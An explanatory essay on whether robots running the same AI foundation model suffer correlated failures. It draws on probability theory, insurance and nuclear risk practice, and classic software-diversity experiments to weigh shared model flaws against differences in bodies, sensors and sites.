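# Do different bodies and workplaces keep robot failures independent when robots share an AI model?

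## Robots that share a model but not a body

A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers reuse to control many robots or perform many tasks, with or without further training. One important type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. With a foundation model, robot makers can start from parameters that someone else has trained. In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, Jayaraj (2026) mentions several now in circulation: OpenVLA, an open model trained on 970,000 recorded episodes of robots handling objects; Nvidia's downloadable GR00T models; and a model from the start-up Skild AI, which has worked with the established robot-arm makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots.

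One AI model can control robots with very different embodiments, meaning their bodies, including joints, hands or grippers, sensors and motors. In the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind showed one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's trained parameters) operating the two-armed ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid, with no extra training for any of them. The company's earlier on-device model had needed a separate checkpoint for each body. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a newer on-device model that adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

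Robots that run the same trained model share any weakness in its parameters. Whether this also leads them to have the same accidents is disputed, though the two sides rarely address each other. Robotics engineers tend to emphasize how much machines and workplaces differ, while researchers on AI risk, and lately some insurers, emphasize what the machines have in common.

### One instruction, from camera to motor

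Suppose two robots from different makers run the same model, and each receives the instruction "put the cup on the shelf".

The first stage is the camera, which comes from the robot's maker. One robot's camera may look down from a mast while the other's is mounted on its wrist, so the two images differ even if the cups and shelves are identical. The model then identifies what is in the image and where it is, using the same parameters in both robots.

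The model also does the planning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a design that splits the work between two models. An orchestrator breaks the task into steps, such as picking up the cup and setting it down on the shelf, and checks after each step whether it succeeded. It can also use outside information. When told to pack a suitcase for London, for example, it checks a weather forecast and includes the rain jacket in its instructions. The second model, the VLA itself, turns each step into a few seconds of movement, sometimes after writing an intermediate instruction such as "close the gripper".

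Movement commands are harder to share between robots than goals or plans. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) rank what robots can share by its distance from physical execution. Goals and plans are furthest from execution and often transfer between robots. Object recognition is closer. Actions are close to execution and depend heavily on the target robot's joints and control system. Two robots may both accept a command to move the hand ten centimetres and still behave differently, and a hand with a different number of fingers needs a different grasp for the same cup. Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the distance between what robots share and what a particular robot can execute.

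Each robot maker supplies its own controller, the software and electronics that turn the model's commands into motor motion and enforce limits on it. Many VLAs issue commands only once per action or short chunk of actions, whereas a common industrial control loop, as Jayaraj points out, runs about a thousand times a second. The controller therefore handles everything between two commands. Google DeepMind (2025) made the same division when it launched the first Gemini Robotics models. Its planning model can connect to low-level safety controllers "specific to each particular embodiment", which avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a mobile robot from toppling.

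The last stage involves the motors, the fingers and the cup, where the outcome depends on friction, wear and weight, which are also local to each robot. But the orchestrator then has to determine from a new image whether the cup is on the shelf. Both robots depend on the same parameters to detect a problem, such as a cup standing half over the edge.

### Three kinds of error

An execution error occurs when the robot selects the right action but its body performs it wrongly. For example, the fingers close on a cup, a worn pad slips, and the cup falls.

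In a perceptual error, the model misjudges what is in the scene or where things are. For example, it might judge the edge of a shelf to be a few centimetres nearer than it is, so the robot releases a cup short of the shelf and the cup falls.

In a semantic error, the model perceives the scene correctly but is wrong about what it means, what the user asked for or what is dangerous. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot might recognise both the knife and the child, hold the knife firmly and pass it over smoothly.

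These kinds of failure are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested leading models on the ASIMOV-2.0 physical-safety benchmarks and found that they did worse with images or video than with text, so a model that can identify a hazard in a written description may still miss it in a picture. The models also fell short at keeping within the limits of a given body. If a model orders an arm to lift more than it can hold, the failure looks like an execution error in an accident log, though the mistake began in the model.

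The distinction matters for safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* separates semantic, physical and operational safety and treats each as an imperfect barrier. A force limit in the controller, which belongs to the physical layer, will soften a collision but won't stop the robot from gently handing someone a knife. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces how safety concerns have widened over the field's history. Failing components in industrial robots came first, followed by unsafe contact between people and collaborative robots, and then unsafe decisions by AI-driven robots in open surroundings, and all three remain concerns.

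### The sceptical argument

Nobody seems to have published the case for independent failures in full. The version here is assembled from points that robotics engineers have published separately, with some help from safety researchers and insurance writers, most of whom were arguing about something else:

1. Bodies and controllers differ, so one command has different physical effects.
2. Sensors differ, so robots do not misperceive alike.
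3. Sites differ, so robots do not share triggers, the situations in the world that set off errors.
4. Fleets (a fleet being the robots run by one operator) are small.

Therefore physical harm stays local and uncorrelated.

Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, comes closest to making the whole argument. For the first premise, he describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet and lost contact when given the mirrored command. The code was symmetric, but the legs had landed and loaded the body differently. If one machine cannot reproduce a movement on its own two sides, two machines from different factories are unlikely to do better. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that vulnerabilities found on one robot body often fail to transfer to another. But it also notes that the field has no widely adopted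 classification of failures across platforms and no common stress tests, so the observation rests more on scattered experience than on systematic comparison.

The second premise has the weakest published support. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists perception systems among the things that vary between robots, and Jayaraj says that camera geometry shifts even at a single site after the customer has accepted the machine. Neither observation shows that a model given two different views of the same shelf will make different mistakes about it.

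Jayaraj also gives the best support for the third premise. He calls the growing mismatch between the robot that passed its acceptance test and the robot at work in the customer's process "site drift". It happens as fixtures move, dirt builds up and tools wear. When a line stops, the model may be producing exactly what it produced on the day of the test. He writes that a fault on one line often does not generalise to the next. He is explaining why companies struggle to pool fault data, and he contrasts factory work with driving, where workplaces are more alike and fleets do pool their miles. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*, the same robot can carry different risk at two warehouses because their floor layouts differ and their workers deal with the machine differently.

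The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* describes a small deployment in Hangzhou, where 15 robots issue traffic warnings, but it also cites a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 humanoid robots delivered in China in the first half of 2026. Unlike the other three premises, this one limits how much harm a shared error could do at present and has no bearing on whether the errors coincide. It also counts robots by operator, while a flaw in a model reaches the whole model population, meaning all the robots that run the model or its derivatives, whoever makes or operates them.

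The first three premises all concern differences outside the model. Differences between sites affect which situations a robot meets, differences between sensors affect the image that enters the model, and differences between bodies affect how the model's command is carried out. The argument works only if these differences are large enough to keep the model's errors from making the robots fail together.

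### The opposing argument

The opposing argument starts with errors the model makes before any motor turns, such as mistaking a glass shelf for empty space or failing to recognize the danger of a knife near a child. Every robot that runs the model is prone to the same errors, and a better body carries out the mistaken plan more accurately. Improved grippers and controllers should reduce the number of dropped cups over time, but they won't stop a robot from placing a cup exactly where the model wrongly chose to put it. Shared errors should therefore cause a growing share of the harm as hardware improves, and as more robots run the model, more of them will encounter any given situation that triggers an error.

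Insurance analysts have come closest to saying that robots sharing an AI model could fail together. In *Insuring physical AI*, Madhok of the Willis Research Network writes that a software update, a cloud outage, a navigation error or a vulnerability in a widely deployed platform could affect thousands of devices at once, because many organisations may depend on the same AI models, operating systems or suppliers. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many claims arising from one cause in the same period. She says that such scenarios remain speculative, though she also points to a recall of 3,871 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026. Her list mixes different kinds of failure, so a sceptic can accept that a bad update or a cloud outage stops many robots at once and still deny that errors of perception or judgement would coincide.

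The general worry about shared models is older and better developed than the worry about robots that share one, but it focuses on software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, because a fault in a model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to cost. Only well-funded companies can afford to train the leading models, so many AI agents will probably run on a few similar ones and inherit the same failure modes, security holes and biases. The paper's suggested remedies include using more diverse underlying models and releasing updates gradually.

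In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on the same or similar models fail together on the same input. In their imagined fraud-detection system, five agents, all variants of one base model, check each transaction. All five miss a new scheme because the base model misclassifies one pattern of wording, and the system reports high confidence because they all agree.

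Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists two factors that reduce the risk of shared failures for insurers of software agents: each provider maintains several families of models that fail differently, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. A backup is much harder to arrange for a robot. According to Jayaraj, a team that downloads a robot model usually tunes it on data from its own robot and then validates it on that robot. Nobody can do that in the minutes after a fault appears.

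The argument is clearest in finance. In a portfolio of independent risks, the average loss settles towards its expected value as the portfolio grows, which is why an insurer can cover many houses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the risks to a fleet of software agents on one foundation model are not independent, because a bad update or a successful attack hits every agent at once, and adding agents does not average out the loss.

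None of this shows whether robots that share a model fail together. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems of several agents remains limited. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) has since reported a laboratory experiment in which two software agents running the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both agents failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 24%. In some set-ups one agent handed its work to the other, which could by itself spread an error, but agents that never saw each other's output showed the same effect.

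Agents from different vendors also failed together far more often than chance would predict. This may be partly because some missions are too hard for any model. The experiment also gave both agents the same mission every time, while two robots in different kitchens face different cups, shelves and lighting. A sceptic about robots can accept the 90% figure, which shows what happens after a trigger has reached both machines, and still hold the third premise, that a trigger usually doesn't reach both.

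## What it means for robot failures to be independent

Two robots fail independently on a given day if the chance that both fail equals the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second does. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both should fail on about one day in a million. Knowing that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. Independence concerns probabilities, not physical interactions (University of Washington, 2025). Two robots on different continents that never exchange a message can still be dependent.

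Correlation measures how far a pair of robots departs from independence. When each robot fails with chance p, the correlation is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the chance that both robots fail on the same day minus what that chance would be if their failures were independent. Dividing by p(1 − p) makes ρ equal 0 for independent robots and 1 for robots that always fail on the same days. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that the second robot fails on a day when the first does. At p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.25, both robots fail on about one day in 4,000, about 250 times as often as if their failures were independent. For the two software agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which ran the same model on the same missions, a version of the formula that allows for unequal failure rates gives a ρ of about 0.9.

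### One model in two unrelated kitchens

Two events can be dependent overall but independent once a third fact is known. The textbook page *Conditional Independence* defines A and B as conditionally independent given C if P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), where the bar means "given". Once C is known, learning that B happened does not change the probability of A.

A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with two biased coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are independent for anyone who knows which coin it is. Anyone who doesn't know would initially put the chance of heads on the eleventh toss at 50%, but after seeing ten heads in a row would raise it to about 90%, because the coin is almost certainly A. The early tosses are evidence about which coin was picked, but they don't influence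 the later ones.

A shared robot model is like the coin. Suppose two identical robots, with the same checkpoint, cameras and grippers, work in kitchens in different cities. Their model misjudges the edges of glass shelves. Each robot has to use a glass shelf on one day in 1,000, and on that day it drops a cup. The model's failure region, the set of all inputs on which it goes wrong in this way, is the same in both kitchens, so whether a robot fails on a given day depends only on what it encounters that day. If the two robots encounter glass shelves independently, both drop cups on the same day once in a million days, as often as if they had nothing in common. Randomness in the model's output doesn't change this, as long as each robot draws its random numbers separately.

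This result favours the sceptic more than the original argument claimed, because two robots can fail independently even if they share a model, a serious flaw and a body. But it requires a stronger version of the third premise, which says only that sites differ. The situations at the two sites must be unrelated. Two kitchens that look nothing alike can still face related situations, for example if both receive the same newly designed cup in the same week. The sites also don't have to look different, since two identical kitchens may never have difficult situations on the same day.

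The law of total covariance makes the condition exact. Covariance is the numerator of ρ, the excess of joint failures over what independence would give. Let F be 1 if the first robot fails on a given day and 0 if it doesn't, let G be the same for the second robot, and let Z stand for everything the two have in common, such as a weakness in the model, the weather or the date of an update. Then

cov(F, G) = E[cov(F, G | Z)] + cov(E[F | Z], E[G | Z]),

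where E means the average. The first term is the dependence that remains, on average, after Z is known. The second is the dependence that arises because both robots' chances of failing move with Z. If Z really does include everything they share, the first term is zero. For identical robots the second term is then simply the variance of their common chance of failing. With the MIT coins, that chance is either 0.9 or 0.1, its variance is 0.16, and the correlation between any two tosses comes to 0.64.

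This formula shows whether each premise of the sceptical argument affects ρ. Unrelated sites shrink Z because the robots have less in common. Different bodies and sensors affect the second term, but they help only if the conditions that raise one robot's chance of failing don't also raise the other's. The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula because ρ describes a pair of robots.

### Triggers that arrive together and flaws that nobody knows about

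The shared factor Z may be an event, such as a trigger that reaches many robots within a short period and can make them fail at about the same time. Z may also be an undiscovered defect in the model. Every robot has this defect from the day it is installed, but the accidents it causes may happen months apart and on different continents.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) documents a small simultaneous failure in a real fleet. For most of a working day, 96 robots practised under a shared policy, and 22 of them stopped at least once, in 30 incidents. Four robots, numbered 44 to 47, stopped within two minutes of each other because a host computer ran out of memory. If the 30 incidents had been independent, four stops so close together would happen in only one or two such runs in a hundred. Most of the trouble was local, however. In the ten minutes after a typical fault event, the fleet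 completed 99% as many attempts at its task as in the ten minutes before. Computing or network faults started 19 of the incidents, hardware faults started 9, and robots that weren't ready accounted for 2. None began with a wrong decision by the policy, so the incidents are no evidence about perceptual or semantic errors. They do show that a correlated failure can be partial, since a common cause stopped four robots without stopping the other 92.

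The structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if the analyst sees none. They point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who misjudges the type of uncertainty may overlook this. Uncertainty about an undiscovered flaw in a robot's AI model is epistemic, since more testing could expose the flaw. Uncertainty about when an unforeseen trigger will arrive is closer to aleatory.

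Nuclear safety analysts apply the same idea. When a deficiency is found in one component, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, raises that component's chance of failure in its risk model. Even if the other components in its backup group still work, the NRC also adjusts the group's chance of a common-cause failure. In such a failure, one cause disables several similar components that are meant to back each other up. According to the NRC, experience shows that this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

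Robot failures can be "local and uncorrelated" in one sense but not in another. A thousand robots at unrelated sites could share an undiscovered flaw and still have accidents that are local and don't cluster on any one day. Someone who already knew about the flaw would be right to call these failures independent, but for someone who didn't, the first accident would raise the expected number of accidents at every other site.

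This second kind of dependence comes from not knowing which flaws the shared model has. It exists only in the observer's mind, since the robots behave the same whatever anyone knows about them. A shared flaw alone is therefore not enough reason to predict a sudden wave of accidents. But people have to price, approve and install robots before they know the model's flaws, and for those decisions this dependence matters as much as the other kind.

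### Three fleets of 1,000 robots

Fleets with the same average failure rate can fail in very different patterns. In an invented example, three fleets each have 1,000 robots, and each robot fails about once every 1,000 days on average, so each fleet averages about one failure a day.

In the first fleet, failures are independent. There are no failures on 37% of days, one on another 37%, and two or more on the rest. The chance of ten or more in a day is about 1 in 10 million, or one such day in roughly 25,000 years.

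The second fleet has a shared trigger. On an ordinary day, each robot has a 0.0005 chance of failing, half the overall average. But on one day in 1,000, a condition arises that gives each robot a 0.5 chance of failing. The fleet therefore has about one failure every two days on ordinary days, and about 500 failures in a single day about every 2.7 years. Half of its failures happen on those rare days. The correlation between any two robots is about 0.25. An operator who reviews one year of records has a 69% chance of finding no such day, and in that case would conclude that the robots are twice as safe as they are.

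The third fleet may have a shared defect. There is a 95% chance that the model is sound and each robot fails with chance 0.0005 a day, and a 5% chance that the model is flawed and each robot fails with chance 0.0105 a day. The average over both possibilities is again 0.001. The fleet will average either 0.5 or 10.5 failures a day, and that rate will continue until someone changes the model. A flawed fleet has no spike, but between 5 and 17 failures on nearly every day.

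| | Independent | Shared trigger | Shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 | 1, before anyone knows whether the model is flawed |
| Usual day | 0 to 2 failures | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 if sound, about 10 if flawed |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Correlation between two robots, one day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Correlation between two robots' yearly totals | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

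In the third fleet, the daily correlation is only 0.005, but ten failures in a day are about 300,000 times more likely than they would be if failures were independent. Correlation can also depend on the period over which failures are counted. In the second fleet, whether the trigger occurs on one day doesn't affect whether it occurs on the next, so the correlation is the same over a day or a year. A defect persists, so its effect builds up over a year until the number of failures in one robot is a good guide to the number in another.

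In the third fleet, if the first robot to go into service fails on its first day, the chance that the model is flawed rises from 5% to about 53%. The chance that a second robot, in another building, fails the next day rises from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 6 in 1,000. In the first fleet, the same failure would not change the second robot's chance of failing.

Even an accurate ρ does not determine how many robots fail together. Suppose the second fleet's trigger came only once in 4,000 days but stopped every robot, and the chance of failure on other days were 0.00075. Both p and ρ would be almost unchanged, so researchers could not distinguish the two arrangements by studying pairs of robots. But all 1,000 robots would fail at once about every 11 years, which would in practice never happen with a trigger that spares each robot with chance one half.

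Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlation between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 language models tested got the same 17 wrong (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a cluster of problems that every model fails. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. As with the two software agents, every model received the same questions.

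### Which case matters to whom

Emergency services have to cope with the worst day, so the shared trigger matters most to them. In the independent fleet, there would probably be about seven failures on the busiest day in a century. A flawed model would cause about ten every day, which is worse, but a city can hire for a steady load. The shared trigger's 500 failures in one day would be much harder to prepare for, at least if the robots are close together. The same 500 failures spread over a continent might not strain any single ambulance service.

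Operators who rely on spare robots face a similar problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for the availability of robots that would service data centres in orbit. It starts with the usual calculation for spares, which assumes that failures are independent. In the paper's example, enough robots are working 99.95% of the time under that assumption. The formula then multiplies this figure by the chance that no common failure disables the fleet. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a common failure lowers availability to 99.85% and triples the expected downtime. Extra robots can't recover that loss, so the paper proposes independent power supplies, independent recovery software and mechanical parts that work without either.

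Both kinds of dependence matter to an insurer, but a shared defect may cost more than a shared trigger, even though it is less dramatic. The independent fleet would have about 365 failures a year, give or take 40. The fleet with a shared trigger would have about 180 in most years and about 680 in a year with one bad day. The fleet with a shared defect would have more than 3,800 if the defect were never fixed, so a premium based on an average of one failure a day would be far too low. An insurer that prepares only for catastrophic days would miss this risk. But the loss from a defect depends on how long it goes unnoticed, and after ten days it would be only about 105 failures, whereas the 500 failures from a trigger happen before anyone can respond.

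In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) similarly use different measures for a single deployment and a whole population. For a single software agent, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm can spread. Applied to one robot at a time, this calculation would rate all three fleets the same if every failure did equal damage. For a population, they use expected shortfall, which is the average loss across a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Over the worst one day in 1,000, that average would be between five and six failures for the independent fleet and about 500 for the fleet with a shared trigger. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own figures as illustrative and write about financial software, but the same choice of measure applies to robots.

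Regulators have disagreed, and have sometimes been inconsistent, about whether harm is worse when it is clustered than when the same amount is spread out. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for sites with major chemical hazards and has since withdrawn, defined societal risk as the relationship between how often an event happens and how many people it affects. That definition distinguishes the fleet with a shared trigger from the other two. But the same guidance mentioned research that questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to base their judgements on the expected loss of life, which is the same for all three fleets.

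A shared defect gives a regulator more evidence, because it shows up quickly in pooled records. The owner of one flawed robot would wait about three months, on average, for its first failure, and then couldn't tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad model. Someone with reports from all 1,000 robots would know almost at once, because a flawed fleet would have a failure almost every day, while a sound fleet would have none on most days. But the reports would have to cover every robot that uses the model, and those robots may belong to hundreds of owners who each see only a few accidents.

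A person standing near one robot has little reason to care whether other robots fail on the same day. In the first two fleets, that person's risk is about one failure in 1,000 days. In the third, it is either half that or more than ten times as much, so no one actually faces the average risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes an approach to regulation that starts from each individual's right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often means setting a maximum risk that no one may be made to bear, whatever the benefits to others. If the limit were one failure in 200 days, the third fleet's average risk would be within it, but everyone near a robot would face a risk above the limit if the model turned out to be flawed. Until people know whether it is flawed, an accident with the same model in another city is useful information for someone who works beside one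 of these robots, even if the two sites have nothing else in common.

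## When the same software fails in one place and not in another

Two robots can fail together only if a difficult situation reaches both of them. The outcome then depends on whether they differ enough for one to cope where the other fails. Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1970s, because a backup program is useless if it fails whenever the original does.

A backup can be made different in at least three ways. Design diversity means running different programs written to do the same job. Data diversity means running the same program on slightly altered inputs. Environmental diversity means running the same program on the same inputs under different conditions, such as after a restart or on another computer.

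Two robots that share a model have data diversity, because their cameras give the model different images of the same shelf. They also have environmental diversity if each runs the model on its own computer, with its own workload and time since the last restart. They have no design diversity in the model, however. Their controllers may be different programs, but a controller acts only after the model has output an action. A robot maker that tunes the model on its own data adds a little design diversity, though every tuned version starts from the same parameters.

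### Separately written programs

Design diversity seems the most powerful of the three, since people who work separately should make different mistakes. Engineers were relying on it by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways also used two for its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

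In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 radar points, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

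Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. One pair of programs, written at different universities, failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

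About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but some students checked for only one of these angles. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students made the same mistake, but it affected different sets of inputs because the rest of their code differed.

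The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. The experiment also did not show that separate programs are useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. In their model, some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail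 on one input in a million. In fact they both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because all their failures fall on the same hard inputs. In general,

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty,

where an input's difficulty is the chance that a program written for the job fails on it. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs produced by different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. If the second method in the example had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two programs would never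 fail together. Requiring programmers to use different methods may therefore reduce joint failures more than having them work separately.

This version of the model also applies to two robots that share an AI model, if the "input" is the scene in front of them and the two "methods" are their two ways of viewing it. The AI model may misread a scene from a mast camera but find the same scene easy from a wrist camera. Whether the robots fail together depends on how much the scenes that are hard for one overlap with those that are hard for the other.

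Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the million cases that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the failures came from one geometry error. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different.

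Backups still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average fell from 387 to 131 per million. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily removes a single program's errors. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

Design differences in author, company and programming language were therefore not enough to make failures independent. Robots that share a model have to rely instead on differences in their surroundings and inputs.

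### The same program under other conditions

Restarting a computer often cures a fault even though the program hasn't changed. In software engineering, a Bohrbug, named after the physicist Niels Bohr and his simple model of the atom, is a fault that causes a failure whenever the same input returns. A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, seems to come and go. According to Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, a Bohrbug involves only direct factors, while a Mandelbug involves at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of other programs or the state of the computer's memory.

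During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot missile-defence system at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system made a small error in converting time, and the error grew the longer the system ran. A recently restarted system with the same software would have had almost no error.

A second copy of the same software can therefore be a useful backup. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) describes two commercial systems, an IBM server cluster and Avaya's gateway servers, whose operators successfully handle Mandelbugs, faults that are hard to reproduce because they depend on complex conditions. They use environmental diversity, which includes retrying, rebooting and switching to an identical copy. The copy contains the same fault, but the conditions that trigger it are usually absent.

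How much this helps depends on how common Mandelbugs are. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated that roughly 20% to 40% of the faults in another product were Mandelbugs, and called this range very comparable to the NASA result. On those figures, most faults in ordinary software would recur when another machine received the same input.

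Robots have both kinds of bug. The four robots that stopped when their host computer ran out of memory failed because of the conditions around the software. But a perceptual or semantic error behaves more like a Bohrbug. The same image and instruction, passed through the same parameters, will give the same result, or one from the same range if the model chooses its output partly at random. Restarting a robot won't help it see a glass shelf. For errors of this kind, the sceptic's argument holds only if the robots receive sufficiently different images.

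### The same program on altered inputs

*Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) proposed deliberately altering a program's inputs. Sensors are imprecise, so a slightly different reading may describe the world as well as the original, and a program that fails on one may succeed on the other. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes an earlier version of the paper with results for seven faults from the anti-missile programs.

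For each input that made a program fail, Ammann and Knight made 50 altered versions by moving every radar point a short distance in a random direction, then ran the program again on each. Even the largest shift they tried, 0.1, was small, because the coordinates ranged from −40 to 40 and the original experiment had rounded them to the nearest 0.1. The table shows how often an altered input still made the program fail.

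| Fault | Points moved by 0.001 | Points moved by 0.01 | Points moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 90% | 39% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 59% | 26% |
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest shift was enough to escape four of the seven faults. Repeated attempts helped with two of the other three. With the largest shift and up to three retries, 3% of the original failures remained for fault 7.1 and 7% for fault 9.1, but 75% remained for fault 6.2.

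If the first robot's image makes the model fail, and the second robot's image is an altered version of it, the percentage in the table corresponds to the chance that the second robot fails too. The retries matter less for this comparison because they require a check that recognises a wrong answer. Ammann and Knight assumed a perfect check, but a robot that has misjudged the edge of a shelf may have no way of knowing that it should look again.

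Ammann and Knight explained the differences between faults by the size and shape of each fault's failure region, the set of inputs on which it causes a failure. They mapped slices through two of these regions by changing two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. Testing points 0.2 apart was enough to show the shape of the region for fault 6.2, but for fault 6.3 they had to test points 0.000001 apart. A shift of 0.001 moves an input far outside the region for fault 6.3, whereas an input in the region for fault 6.2 usually stays there after a shift of 0.1.

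### Narrow and wide failure regions

An example with cameras shows how the width of a failure region determines whether two robots fail together. Suppose a model misjudges the edge of a shelf whenever it views the shelf from within a band of angles w degrees wide. Two robots face the same scene with cameras mounted d degrees apart, and the scene is equally likely to be at any angle.

If the first robot fails, its viewing angle is somewhere in the band, with every position equally likely. The second robot's angle is d degrees further along, so it falls outside the band only if the first robot's angle was in the last d degrees. Those last d degrees make up d/w of the band. Therefore

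P(second fails | first fails) = 1 − d/w,

or zero if d exceeds w.

When two robots' cameras are 10 degrees apart and their shared model fails within a 4-degree band of camera angles, the second robot never fails when the first does. If the band is 20 degrees wide, the second robot fails half the time when the first does, and if it is 60 degrees wide, 83% of the time. Only the width of the band differs between the three cases.

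In the narrow case, the two robots never fail together, which is better than independence would give. Each fails at 4 of 360 degrees, or about 1% of scenes, so independent robots would occasionally fail at the same time. Littlewood and Miller's model allows this negative covariance, which here comes from a difference in camera position alone.

Suppose 1,000 robots face the same scene with their cameras spread evenly over 20 degrees. If the software fails only within a band of camera angles 4 degrees wide, no more than 200 robots can fail at once. If all the cameras were at the same angle, all 1,000 would fail together. But at least one robot is likely to fail in about 7% of scenes when the cameras are spread out, compared with about 1% when they are at the same angle. The average number of failures per scene is 11 in both arrangements, so varying the camera angles spreads the failures over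 more scenes without reducing their total.

With a band 60 degrees wide, the same spread of camera angles does much less to prevent shared failures. All 1,000 robots still fail together in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% if every camera were at the same angle. An operator would need much larger differences between cameras to stop the robots from all failing at once.

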